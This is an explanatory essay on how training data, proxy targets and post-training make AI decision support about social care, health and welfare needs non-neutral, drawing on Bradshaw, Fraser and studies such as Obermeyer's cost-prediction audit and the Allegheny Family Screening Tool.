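# Why AI advice about people's needs is not neutral: training data, planners' judgements and institutional remedies

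## What is AI decision support, and what would make its advice neutral?

AI decision support is software that produces a score, summary, ranking or recommendation to inform a decision that a person formally makes. Public bodies, health systems, aid agencies and city authorities use it to help planners judge who needs what. A planner here is anyone who assesses needs or allocates services for an institution, such as a social worker, health manager, aid analyst or budget official.

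An officer in an English council's adult social care team might, for example, have to decide how much help at home to offer Mrs Ellis, who is 84, lives alone in a village and fell twice in the spring. Her file goes back eleven years, and last week a colleague visited her and recorded the conversation. The officer does not have an afternoon to go through the file and the recording, so reads a one-page summary that an AI system drafted and the colleague checked.

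Mrs Ellis is fictional, but councils work in much this way. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official record from December 2025, describes a tool that transcribes conversations between staff and residents and uses an OpenAI language model to draft a summary. Staff must check and correct the draft before pasting it into the case system. The project allows for up to 6,000 hours of recordings in a year. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, 85 UK councils use the same tool, which also suggests actions.

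According to Newcastle's record, the tool makes no decisions, but its summaries inform care planning and assessments, which is enough to make it decision support. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, gathered the views of suppliers, sector bodies and council staff, and found that councils wanted help distinguishing transcription from inference or decision support. Contributors worried that a reader could lose track of what the person said, what the software inferred and what the professional concluded.

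### Scores and language models

Two families of system matter most for advice about need, and they get their assumptions from different places.

A predictive score is a number that estimates how likely some outcome is for a person or a place. To build one, developers take administrative records of past cases and pick an outcome they contain, such as admission to a care home. An algorithm then adjusts the weight of each item in the record (age, diagnosis, earlier services) until its estimates come as close as possible to what happened in those cases. Staff enter Mrs Ellis's details into the finished formula and get her score.

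Nobody can observe need directly, so the chosen outcome serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for need. The choice of proxy can matter a great deal. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) describes how Nevada replaced an income-based formula for extra school funding with a score for the risk of not graduating. The number of students who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000 because the definition of a student in need had changed.

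Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, called the training corpus. In a later stage, called post-training, they adjust the model with sample answers and ratings of its own answers, so that it responds in the ways they prefer. Depending on its instructions, the same model can then summarise a file, sort cases into categories or advise on a care plan. Camden Council, which uses the same note-taking tool, tells residents that it has agreed built-in prompts with the supplier to extract the "relevant parts of the conversation", so somebody decided what was relevant before Mrs Ellis spoke.

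A score built from Newcastle's records would at least reflect Newcastle's own past decisions, good or bad. But outside companies manage the language model and do not retrain it on council data, so its tendencies come from text and ratings that nobody at the council chose.

### Why need is a judgement as well as a measurement

The officer's question calls for a value judgement as well as a measurement of whether Mrs Ellis can get into the bath. Bradshaw (1972), following Ronald Walton, argued in *A taxonomy of social need* that calling someone needy is a value judgement. Whoever does so claims that the person is in a certain state, that this state is incompatible with the values of their society, and that it should therefore change. An officer who visits Mrs Ellis can establish that she washes at the sink because she is afraid of the bath, but not whether a woman of 84 ought to have a proper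 bath, how often, or at whose expense.

Bradshaw found administrators and researchers using four different definitions of need, and Mrs Ellis comes out differently under each.

- **Normative need** is need by the standard of an expert or authority. Her council holds that a person who cannot wash safely alone needs help with it, so she qualifies.
- **Felt need** is what the person wants. She told the visitor that she manages her washing perfectly well and that what she misses is company. Bradshaw thought felt need inadequate by itself, because people may not know what services exist, or may be reluctant to admit that they are losing their independence.
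- **Expressed need** is felt need turned into action, usually a request. Two years ago she asked for a grab rail. Her file contains no other request.
- **Comparative need** comes from looking at who already receives a service. If other people of her age with the same difficulties have a carer every morning and she has none, then she is in need.

Mrs Ellis has a normative and comparative need for home care, but not a felt or expressed one. Bradshaw put health visitors' unwanted calls on new mothers in the same category. Her need for company is the reverse. She feels it, but Bradshaw listed loneliness, with a "perhaps", among the felt needs that social services do not exist to meet. A council today might well disagree. Bradshaw expected such changes, since normative standards change with knowledge and a society's values.

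Suppose one draft of the summary begins "Unable to wash safely, two recent falls" and another begins "Manages own washing, would like more company". Both are faithful to the file. The officer might offer a carer's visit every morning after reading the first and a leaflet about a lunch club after reading the second.

Bradshaw advised keeping the definitions separate. In his example, a housing authority asks a researcher how many elderly people need public housing. The researcher reports a figure for every combination of the four definitions and leaves the authority to decide which combinations count as "real need". Bradshaw noted that the comparative measure would add little to the normative one, because the authority had chosen its existing tenants by its own norms, and people who resembled those tenants would largely meet the same norms. A score trained on records of who received care can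 likewise reproduce the norms used to decide who received it.

Bradshaw left the final choice to the policymaker, but the philosopher Nancy Fraser saw that choice as itself a political contest. In *The Struggle over Needs*, Fraser (1989) rejected the idea that officials simply discover needs and then meet them or fail to. In the version of the essay in her *Fortunes of Feminism*, she begins with claims of the form "A needs X in order to Y". No one disputes the most general claims, such as that homeless people need shelter in order to live. Disagreement starts with more specific claims, such as whether they need a hostel bed or a permanent home, and whether they need a rent subsidy, a job or day care for their children in order to keep that home. Mrs Ellis needs a carer in order to wash. She may also need the village bus service restored in order to see anyone, but social care departments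 do not run buses.

Institutions settle these chains as they provide services. Fraser argues that professionals redefine a contested need as something a bureaucracy can deliver, and the person becomes a "case" who receives a service others have already defined. Her main example is American shelters for battered women. The activists who set up the early shelters believed that women needed jobs, day care and affordable permanent housing to be free of violent men. Local government funding then brought accreditation rules and professional social workers, and the focus narrowed to each woman's low self-esteem.

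AI note-taking tools enter this process when they condense assessment meetings into standardised templates, as *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes. A template with a box for personal care but none for the bus already leaves out part of Mrs Ellis's chain. Fraser wrote in an earlier essay that welfare practices lend contestable interpretations of need "an aura of facticity", and a typed summary probably does the same. Le and Espinoza worry that officials can use scores to pass off a cut in services as the impartial result of a data-driven system.

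People also learn to describe their needs in terms that the institution accepts. Fraser cites the historian Linda Gordon, who studied the records of American child-protection agencies from the Progressive Era. Some women whose husbands beat them filed complaints of child abuse, because the agency would act on those, and a few got protection for themselves that way. Software trained only on the complaints would miss the women's own need for protection.

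Even if every account of need is somebody's interpretation, Fraser's 1989 essay offers grounds for preferring one to another, though they are not a proof. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if people reached it through a more inclusive and equal process, and if it does not leave some groups worse off than others. These grounds can be set against the complaint in *On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"* (online 2020), a reply to her earlier essay, that Fraser "leaves needs without foundation". An institution can at least ask who had a say in a summary template and who loses by it.

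### Three meanings of neutral

People who call a tool neutral may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the output does not change with an irrelevant attribute. If Mrs Ellis were Mr Ellis and everything else stayed the same, the summary should stay the same too, apart from the pronouns. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, who compared AI summaries of care notes in this way, takes the formal version from Kusner and colleagues, who call it counterfactual fairness:

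P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every y and every a′

Here A is the attribute (such as gender), X is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the output after someone changes the attribute from a to a′. Every possible output y must be equally likely before and after the change.

A counterfactual swap is a test that makes this change and compares the outputs. It requires two versions of the case, but the officer has only one. That may be why Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, suspects that a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain mistake. Someone also has to decide which attributes are irrelevant. Gender has no obvious bearing on whether a person can climb into a bath, but it is relevant to parts of a medical history.

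A second meaning of neutrality is that the advice matches a stated reference, such as the judgement of experienced assessors or the person's own account. Statistical bias is a systematic departure from such a reference, so a charge of bias means little until someone names the reference.

A tool can pass the swap and still miss the reference. Suppose a council trains a tool on its own records to predict weekly hours of home care. Few carers would travel to the villages, so villagers with Mrs Ellis's difficulties got four hours, while people in town with the same difficulties got seven. The tool predicts four hours for both Mrs Ellis and Mr Ellis, so it passes the swap. But an experienced assessor who visits her would give her seven. Against that reference, the prediction is three hours short for her and for every villager like her. CELCIS's *The ethical implications and challenges of using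 AI in public services* (2026) warns of the same pattern among rural families.

But if the reference is what similar villagers have received in the past, the score is exactly right. The assessor's seven hours measure normative need, and the four hours similar villagers received measure comparative need, so whoever chooses the reference also chooses a definition of need.

In the most demanding sense, advice is neutral only if it rests on no value judgement. If Bradshaw is right, no statement that a person is in need can meet this standard, though whether any advice could is a wider dispute. Value judgements can enter through fixed rules as well as training data. Le and Espinoza compare two American tools that use such rules to rank neighbourhoods for public investment. The federal tool counted a neighbourhood as disadvantaged if it met any one of eight thresholds. California's CalEnviroScreen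 gives a higher score to places that carry several burdens at once, and Le and Espinoza think the federal rule may have under-represented communities of colour by comparison. No technical test can settle whether one severe burden should count for more than four moderate ones.

### Where bias gets in

The modern discussion of biased software goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. They used "bias" in a narrower, moral sense. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, so neither a systematic error with no unfair result nor a single unfair result counts. They divided such bias by its origin into pre-existing, technical and emergent. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, summarises the scheme.

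Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that are usually older than the software, and it can enter even when everyone means well. If past assessors assumed that a daughter living nearby would do the washing, that assumption passes into any score or summary based on their notes.

Technical bias comes from design, including attempts to put human matters into a form a computer can handle. One of the workshop's examples was a mechanical voting machine that put the ballot text well above the eye level of short voters, many of them elderly women. In a care assessment, a yes-or-no box for "can wash unaided" creates a similar problem for a person who can do so only on good days.

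Emergent bias arises in use, typically when a system's users, the state of knowledge or the values around it change. A council might test a note-taking tool on visits in English and later use it on visits with an interpreter, where nobody has checked it. Friedman and colleagues thought that designers could almost always identify pre-existing and technical bias when they built or installed a system, and that only emergent bias could not be identified until people used it. That was reasonable for the software of the 1990s, but it looks optimistic for a language model whose training text the council cannot inspect.

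## How can a score trained on past services mistake provision for need?

A council can inspect its own records, unlike the text behind a language model, but it can still use them to build a score that measures past provision rather than need. In the village example, the records were correct and the tool correctly predicted four hours of home care, but an experienced assessor would have given seven.

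The problem arises when a developer uses a recorded outcome, such as hours of care or money spent, as a proxy for need, because no later step in the procedure refers to need itself. Spending rises with need, but it also depends on whether people asked for help, whether they could get to a clinic and whether the service had room for them. A good prediction of spending reflects all of these factors, so the score partly predicts who will get served.

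Some invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a health authority offers a specialist nurse to everyone on whom it expects to spend at least £7,500 next year. Suppose also that need has a true value, which nobody at the authority can see. Each unit of need leads to £90 of spending in group A but only £60 in group B, perhaps because group B lives further from a hospital. If the predictions are accurate, a person reaches the cut-off when

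need = £7,500 ÷ spending per unit of need

which is about 83 in group A and 125 in group B. Someone in group B with a need of 100 has a predicted cost of £6,000 and gets no nurse. Someone in group A with a need of 85 has a predicted cost of £7,650 and gets one. The authority can compare its predictions with the next year's accounts and find no error at all.

Removing group membership from the data may not help. If the formula also uses last year's spending, it can still reflect group B's lower rate.

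### A health care algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The study became the standard case partly because outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, target and results together. Health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

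The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm produced the scores by predicting each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

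Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

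The researchers then checked whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that the same score R goes with the same average outcome Y in both groups:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs but different levels of illness. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. This was possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, work, child care, patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treated them.

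To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better score would probably not achieve this in practice, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the score is calculated.

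In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. The table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for under each of the three targets.

| Target the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
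| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets, and each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions also captured less of the total cost, which is a drawback for a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. And a count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need, because a patient whom no doctor has diagnosed will have a count of zero.

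### What has changed since 2019

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build such changes into later versions of the score.

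Most of these algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the industry followed. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) still describes cost data as a common basis for allocating resources and identifying high-risk patients. Developers also choose other targets for convenience. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined published designs for clinical decision support and found that developers' reliance on whatever data they had could leave a tool unable to meet its clinical goal. Some designers then cited a different goal to justify continuing.

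Language models can create the same problem through a proxy that no developer chose. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that a language model consistently treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of a more serious condition. In the data, White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients whose conditions were about equally urgent. The model may therefore rate White patients as more urgent because of how they travelled.

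### Does the measure capture the concept?

The cost score lacked what social scientists call construct validity. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as need, vulnerability or risk, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this idea into research on algorithmic fairness in 2021, arguing that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites them for the view that some measurement bias is inevitable, and adds that it is most harmful when it skews the target against a vulnerable group.

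An accuracy figure cannot settle whether a score has construct validity, because it only measures how closely the predictions match the proxy. People who know the field can help by judging whether the measure seems reasonable, and researchers can test whether it predicts what the construct should predict. They can also check whether it is reliable, meaning that the same person gets roughly the same result twice.

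The problem extends beyond scores that an algorithm derives from past cases. Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing first. It asks about health, social vulnerability and housing needs, and a higher total means a higher priority. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined records of 1,495 people who answered it between 2014 and 2016 and found that their total scores did not significantly predict whether they would return to homeless services.

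There are also doubts about the VI-SPDAT's reliability. According to a study summarised by the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), questionnaires in the VI-SPDAT's family were most reliable in their longer versions and when the same provider repeated the assessment often. But many communities start with the short version because it is easier to administer.

Still, a return to services is a questionable test of vulnerability. Someone who goes back to sleeping in a car and never contacts a shelter looks like a success in the records. The score also influences who gets housing, so if the people with the highest scores get the most support, they may return less often because of it, which would make a good score look useless. Petry, Hill and colleagues also studied returns to homelessness in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool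 and Returns*, and warned that the limits of administrative data kept their work from being a formal test of validity. The evidence therefore gives communities reason to distrust the ranking, but it does not prove that the questionnaire picks the wrong people.

### Design choices in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive score in child welfare since 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener sees either a number from 1 to 20 or a label such as "high risk", and decides whether the county should investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals and about 800 items of data.

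That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the developers later dropped this target because it had a weaker link to serious abuse and neglect. This was a good argument about construct validity, since people can report a family repeatedly for many reasons. But removal is also a decision by officials and courts. They don't remove a child whose abuse goes unnoticed, and they may remove some children because their parents are poor or disabled.

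The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group audited a version of the tool that the county was using in 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* points out that the tool predicts the agency's own future actions, and that its scores can influence those actions. The department's current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. If the tool still predicts removal, this wording presents a proxy for harm as harm itself. Kernahan and colleagues found that such imprecise descriptions can hide what a clinical tool cannot do.

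The county's model scores each child separately, but the screener sees one result for the whole household, based largely on its highest-scoring child. In the auditors' example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but the family is labelled high risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. When the auditors applied this rule to the county's data, it labelled 33% of Black households high risk and 20% of other households, although individual scores were distributed similarly in both groups except at the extremes. Household size did not explain the difference. Investigation is the default for households with this label, but supervisors can override it, and *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score.

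The developers also chose which records to use. Several items showed whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. A family can do nothing to remove such a record. The probation item applied to 27% of Black households and 9% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without it, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a child who was later removed has a higher score than a child who was not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The developers could have left out the probation records with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting removal.

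The tool also used records of mental health and other behavioural health care, which could raise a score by up to three points. The records came from public agencies, so a family that paid for private therapy would probably not appear in them. A parent who had sought help from the county could therefore look riskier than an equally troubled parent who had paid for private care.

The county did not answer Ho and Burke's detailed questions about the audit for their 2023 Associated Press report, *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, but it defended its use of disability data. It called the data predictive and added that disabled parents "may also have a need for additional supports and services". They may well have that need, but a high score leads to an investigation, which may not bring the family any support. The county also said that it had removed some items over time,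 including welfare benefits and birth records.

The department's fuller defence is that the tool has made screening fairer. Its 2024 review cites research by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), two of whom led the tool's development. In the version the department summarises, the tool reduced two gaps between Black and White children. The gap in the share of highest-risk reports that led to an investigation fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. A separate evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince also found smaller gaps.

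These findings are compatible with the audit because the county's evidence compares screeners with and without the tool, while the auditors compared the tool with other ways of building it. The tool could have reduced racial gaps and still left them wider than another design would have.

### People who leave no record

When a person has a record, a proxy can at least be compared with other evidence. Mrs Ellis has an eleven-year file, but she might have a neighbour with the same difficulties who has never contacted the council. If the council trains a score on its past clients, the neighbour is not in the data. If it trains the score on all residents and counts everyone without a service as having no need, the neighbour becomes an example of someone who is managing well. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, note that people who are hard to reach are often missing from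 public-sector data because it costs more to collect information about them.

Researchers can seldom measure how much need is missing from service records, because they would have to assess people who never came forward. One exception is UK Biobank, a large British health study that tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of those with blood values in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for it on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

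A single blood test is not a diagnosis, and some diagnoses may be missing because a doctor reasonably decided to leave a borderline result alone. When the study retested people some years later, only 26% of those whose anaemia was still unrecorded remained in the anaemic range. But the gaps did affect models trained on the records. Jeong and colleagues trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood tests, then used each set to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. The models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values.

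Checking the models against later diagnoses did not reliably expose the problem. For anaemia, the model that best predicted who would get a diagnosis was the worst at identifying who had anaemic blood values when they joined. An institution that tests a score against its own later records could therefore choose the wrong model because it performed well on those records.

Jeong and colleagues found that doctors recorded anaemia more often in the most deprived participants and in non-white participants, and differences in severity did not explain this. For diabetes, simple comparisons between groups showed no significant difference, but recording was slower for non-white participants after adjustment for other characteristics. The missing people are therefore not always the poorest or those from ethnic minorities, so an institution has to measure the direction of the gap for each condition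 or service. The study itself missed some people, because it included only those who had been registered with a general practice for at least a year.

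## How does training text become a language model's default answer?

People who are missing from service records can also be missing from a language model's training text. If Mrs Ellis's neighbour has never contacted the council, she has probably never written about her life online either. A model learns about women like her from what other people have written.

### Who writes the text, and about what

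Developers take most of a training corpus from the public web. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open model family whose base version learned from 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can list everyone who wrote that much text, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these people contributed without knowing it. English takes up a much larger share of the web than of the world's conversations. Minority dialects and languages with little digital text are scarce in the corpus from the start.

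How often people write about something also differs from how often it happens. They write about what is new, alarming or in dispute, and seldom about what they take for granted. A newspaper reports on a care home that neglected its residents, but not on carers who arrived on time. Organisations also pay staff to write about their own programmes. A charity may publish a long evaluation of its befriending scheme, while the loss of a village bus gets a paragraph in the parish magazine. So even a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would be a poor guide to how common a need is.

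### What filters remove

Raw web text is full of spam, duplicates and pornography, so developers filter it. A blocklist drops any text that contains a listed word. A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, and that a tiny "golden" subset would lack the diversity needed for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict words. Filtering is therefore useful, but it requires someone to decide which text is bad.

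Two earlier studies showed how filtering training text can favour some people's writing over others'. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a cleaned web corpus whose makers had used a blocklist of sexual words. Such lists also removed non-pornographic writing by sex educators and by gay and transgender people, along with harmless mentions of body parts. A year later, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on American high school newspapers and found that it gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

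In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 blocklist and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. But another filter, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than others, and a third, a toxicity classifier, flagged 8.1% of mentions of Central Americans, compared with 99.3% for the blocklist.

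The sample included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these percentages show which filters flagged them, but not how much of all writing about women is removed. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

The effect of filtering on the finished model is harder to determine. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models whose developers had varied only the training data. They scored each model on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and an otherwise identical one that calls them diligent. A score of 50% means the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs, so it has no overall leaning.

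Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. In a separate set of smaller models that differed only in their random seed, scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the smaller change could easily be due to chance. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. These results are experimental evidence that the choice of text changes a model's leanings, but a planner cannot infer from a list of filters which way the model will lean. It is still an inference that filtering out a group's writing leads to worse advice about that group.

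### What next-word prediction learns

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, write it in the standard form:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ]

Here zₜ is the token at position t in a text, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the preceding tokens. E is the average over the corpus. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when its assigned probability is close to 1, and adds a great deal as that probability approaches 0.

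Some invented numbers show why this reproduces frequencies. Suppose that 60% of the texts about lonely older people present loneliness as a problem for a personal service, such as a befriender. The other 40% present it as a problem with the place, such as a missing bus. If each framing were a single word and the model gave the personal one a probability of q, the average loss would be

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

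The loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 0.98 at q = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 60:40 split in the text, whether or not that split suits any particular village.

Real models only approximate this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes training 10,000 small models on samples from an artificial language whose true frequencies the researchers knew. Models trained on the smallest samples spread their probabilities too widely, but most of the models were less varied than the language.

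Yahia and colleagues found signs of the same process in natural text. They tracked a model with a billion parameters through training, and its stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while it was also acquiring basic language skills. They then measured how often the words in each test pair occurred together in the corpus, relative to chance. Where the text linked a group more strongly with the stereotyped word, the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. Yahia and colleagues did not test the effect of adding or removing such word pairs, so the correlation does not prove that the pairs caused the stereotypes. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and the pattern appeared in two model families trained on different corpora.

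### How ratings shift the odds

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-word prediction, but on sample answers. Then people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They often train a reward model to predict these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make highly scored answers more likely. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

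Some of the raters are paid annotators. Ziems and colleagues note that the values these annotators apply often come from a project manager or a client. Language models also increasingly replace human raters, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). One version of Olmo 3, for example, learned from sample answers by several of OpenAI's GPT models and from comparisons that a GPT model had judged. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can overrate answers written in the style of the model it was built from, whatever their quality.

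In the textbook version of reinforcement learning, developers look for new probabilities π that earn a high average reward R without moving too far from the original probabilities π₀:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request and y an answer. KL is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero, on the condition that all the probabilities add up to 1, gives

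log π(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + R(x, y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is small, slight differences in reward matter a lot. Suppose the befriender framing scores just 0.1 higher than the bus framing. With β = 1, the 60:40 split becomes 62:38, but with β = 0.1 it becomes 80:20. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, including a weak penalty, make a concentrated result the target of training rather than an accident. Some current recipes, including the main ones for Olmo 3, drop the penalty altogether, so the formula does not describe them exactly.

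Raters may also reward an answer simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model this by splitting the reward into the answer's real quality and a bonus for typical text, α log π₀(y | x), plus noise. With this reward, the formula becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

so any taste for typical text (α above zero) raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one.

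If the two framings are equally good and α is twice β, γ is 3. Raising the original probabilities to the power of 3 gives 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064. Dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives 77% and 23%. Out of 1,000 officers who ask about loneliness, 400 would read about buses if the answers followed the training text. After post-training, about 230 would, and none would if the software always chose the most likely answer, as it does under some settings.

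The third power is only an illustration, but there is evidence that α is above zero. Zhang and colleagues studied 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. This is a correlation, and equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar wording may be easier to read, in which case some of the bonus is deserved.

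### Why a vague request brings out the default

A default answer is what a model produces when the request leaves values, place or population unspecified. The model's probabilities then amount to an average over the situations that the request could describe:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(situation | request) · P(answer | request, situation)

Suppose an officer asks what might help an isolated woman of 84. In 90% of the texts that resemble this request, the person could easily get to a lunch club, and 70% of those texts suggest one. In the other 10%, the person could not easily get there, and only 20% of those texts suggest it. The model therefore gives the lunch club a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. Post-training with γ = 3 would raise this to 86% if all other suggestions are grouped as a single alternative. If the officer adds that the village has no bus, the probability before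 post-training falls to 20%, provided that the corpus contained enough about such villages for the model to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues showed something similar with a much simpler request. When they asked models to name an American state, the models repeatedly gave answers like California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a range of states with probabilities, its figures came close to how often each state appeared in a large training corpus. The model could produce the wider range, but the ordinary request did not bring it out. Even the wider range reflected how often people write about a state rather than how many people live there. Researchers have also measured defaults for questions closer to a planner's work, such as judging cities and dividing budgets.

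### Where variety disappears

The familiarity bonus cannot fully explain narrow answers, because much of the narrowing can happen before anyone compares two answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each request from Olmo 3 models at successive stages of post-training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly.

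| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) | −62% | −38% |
| Comparisons (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

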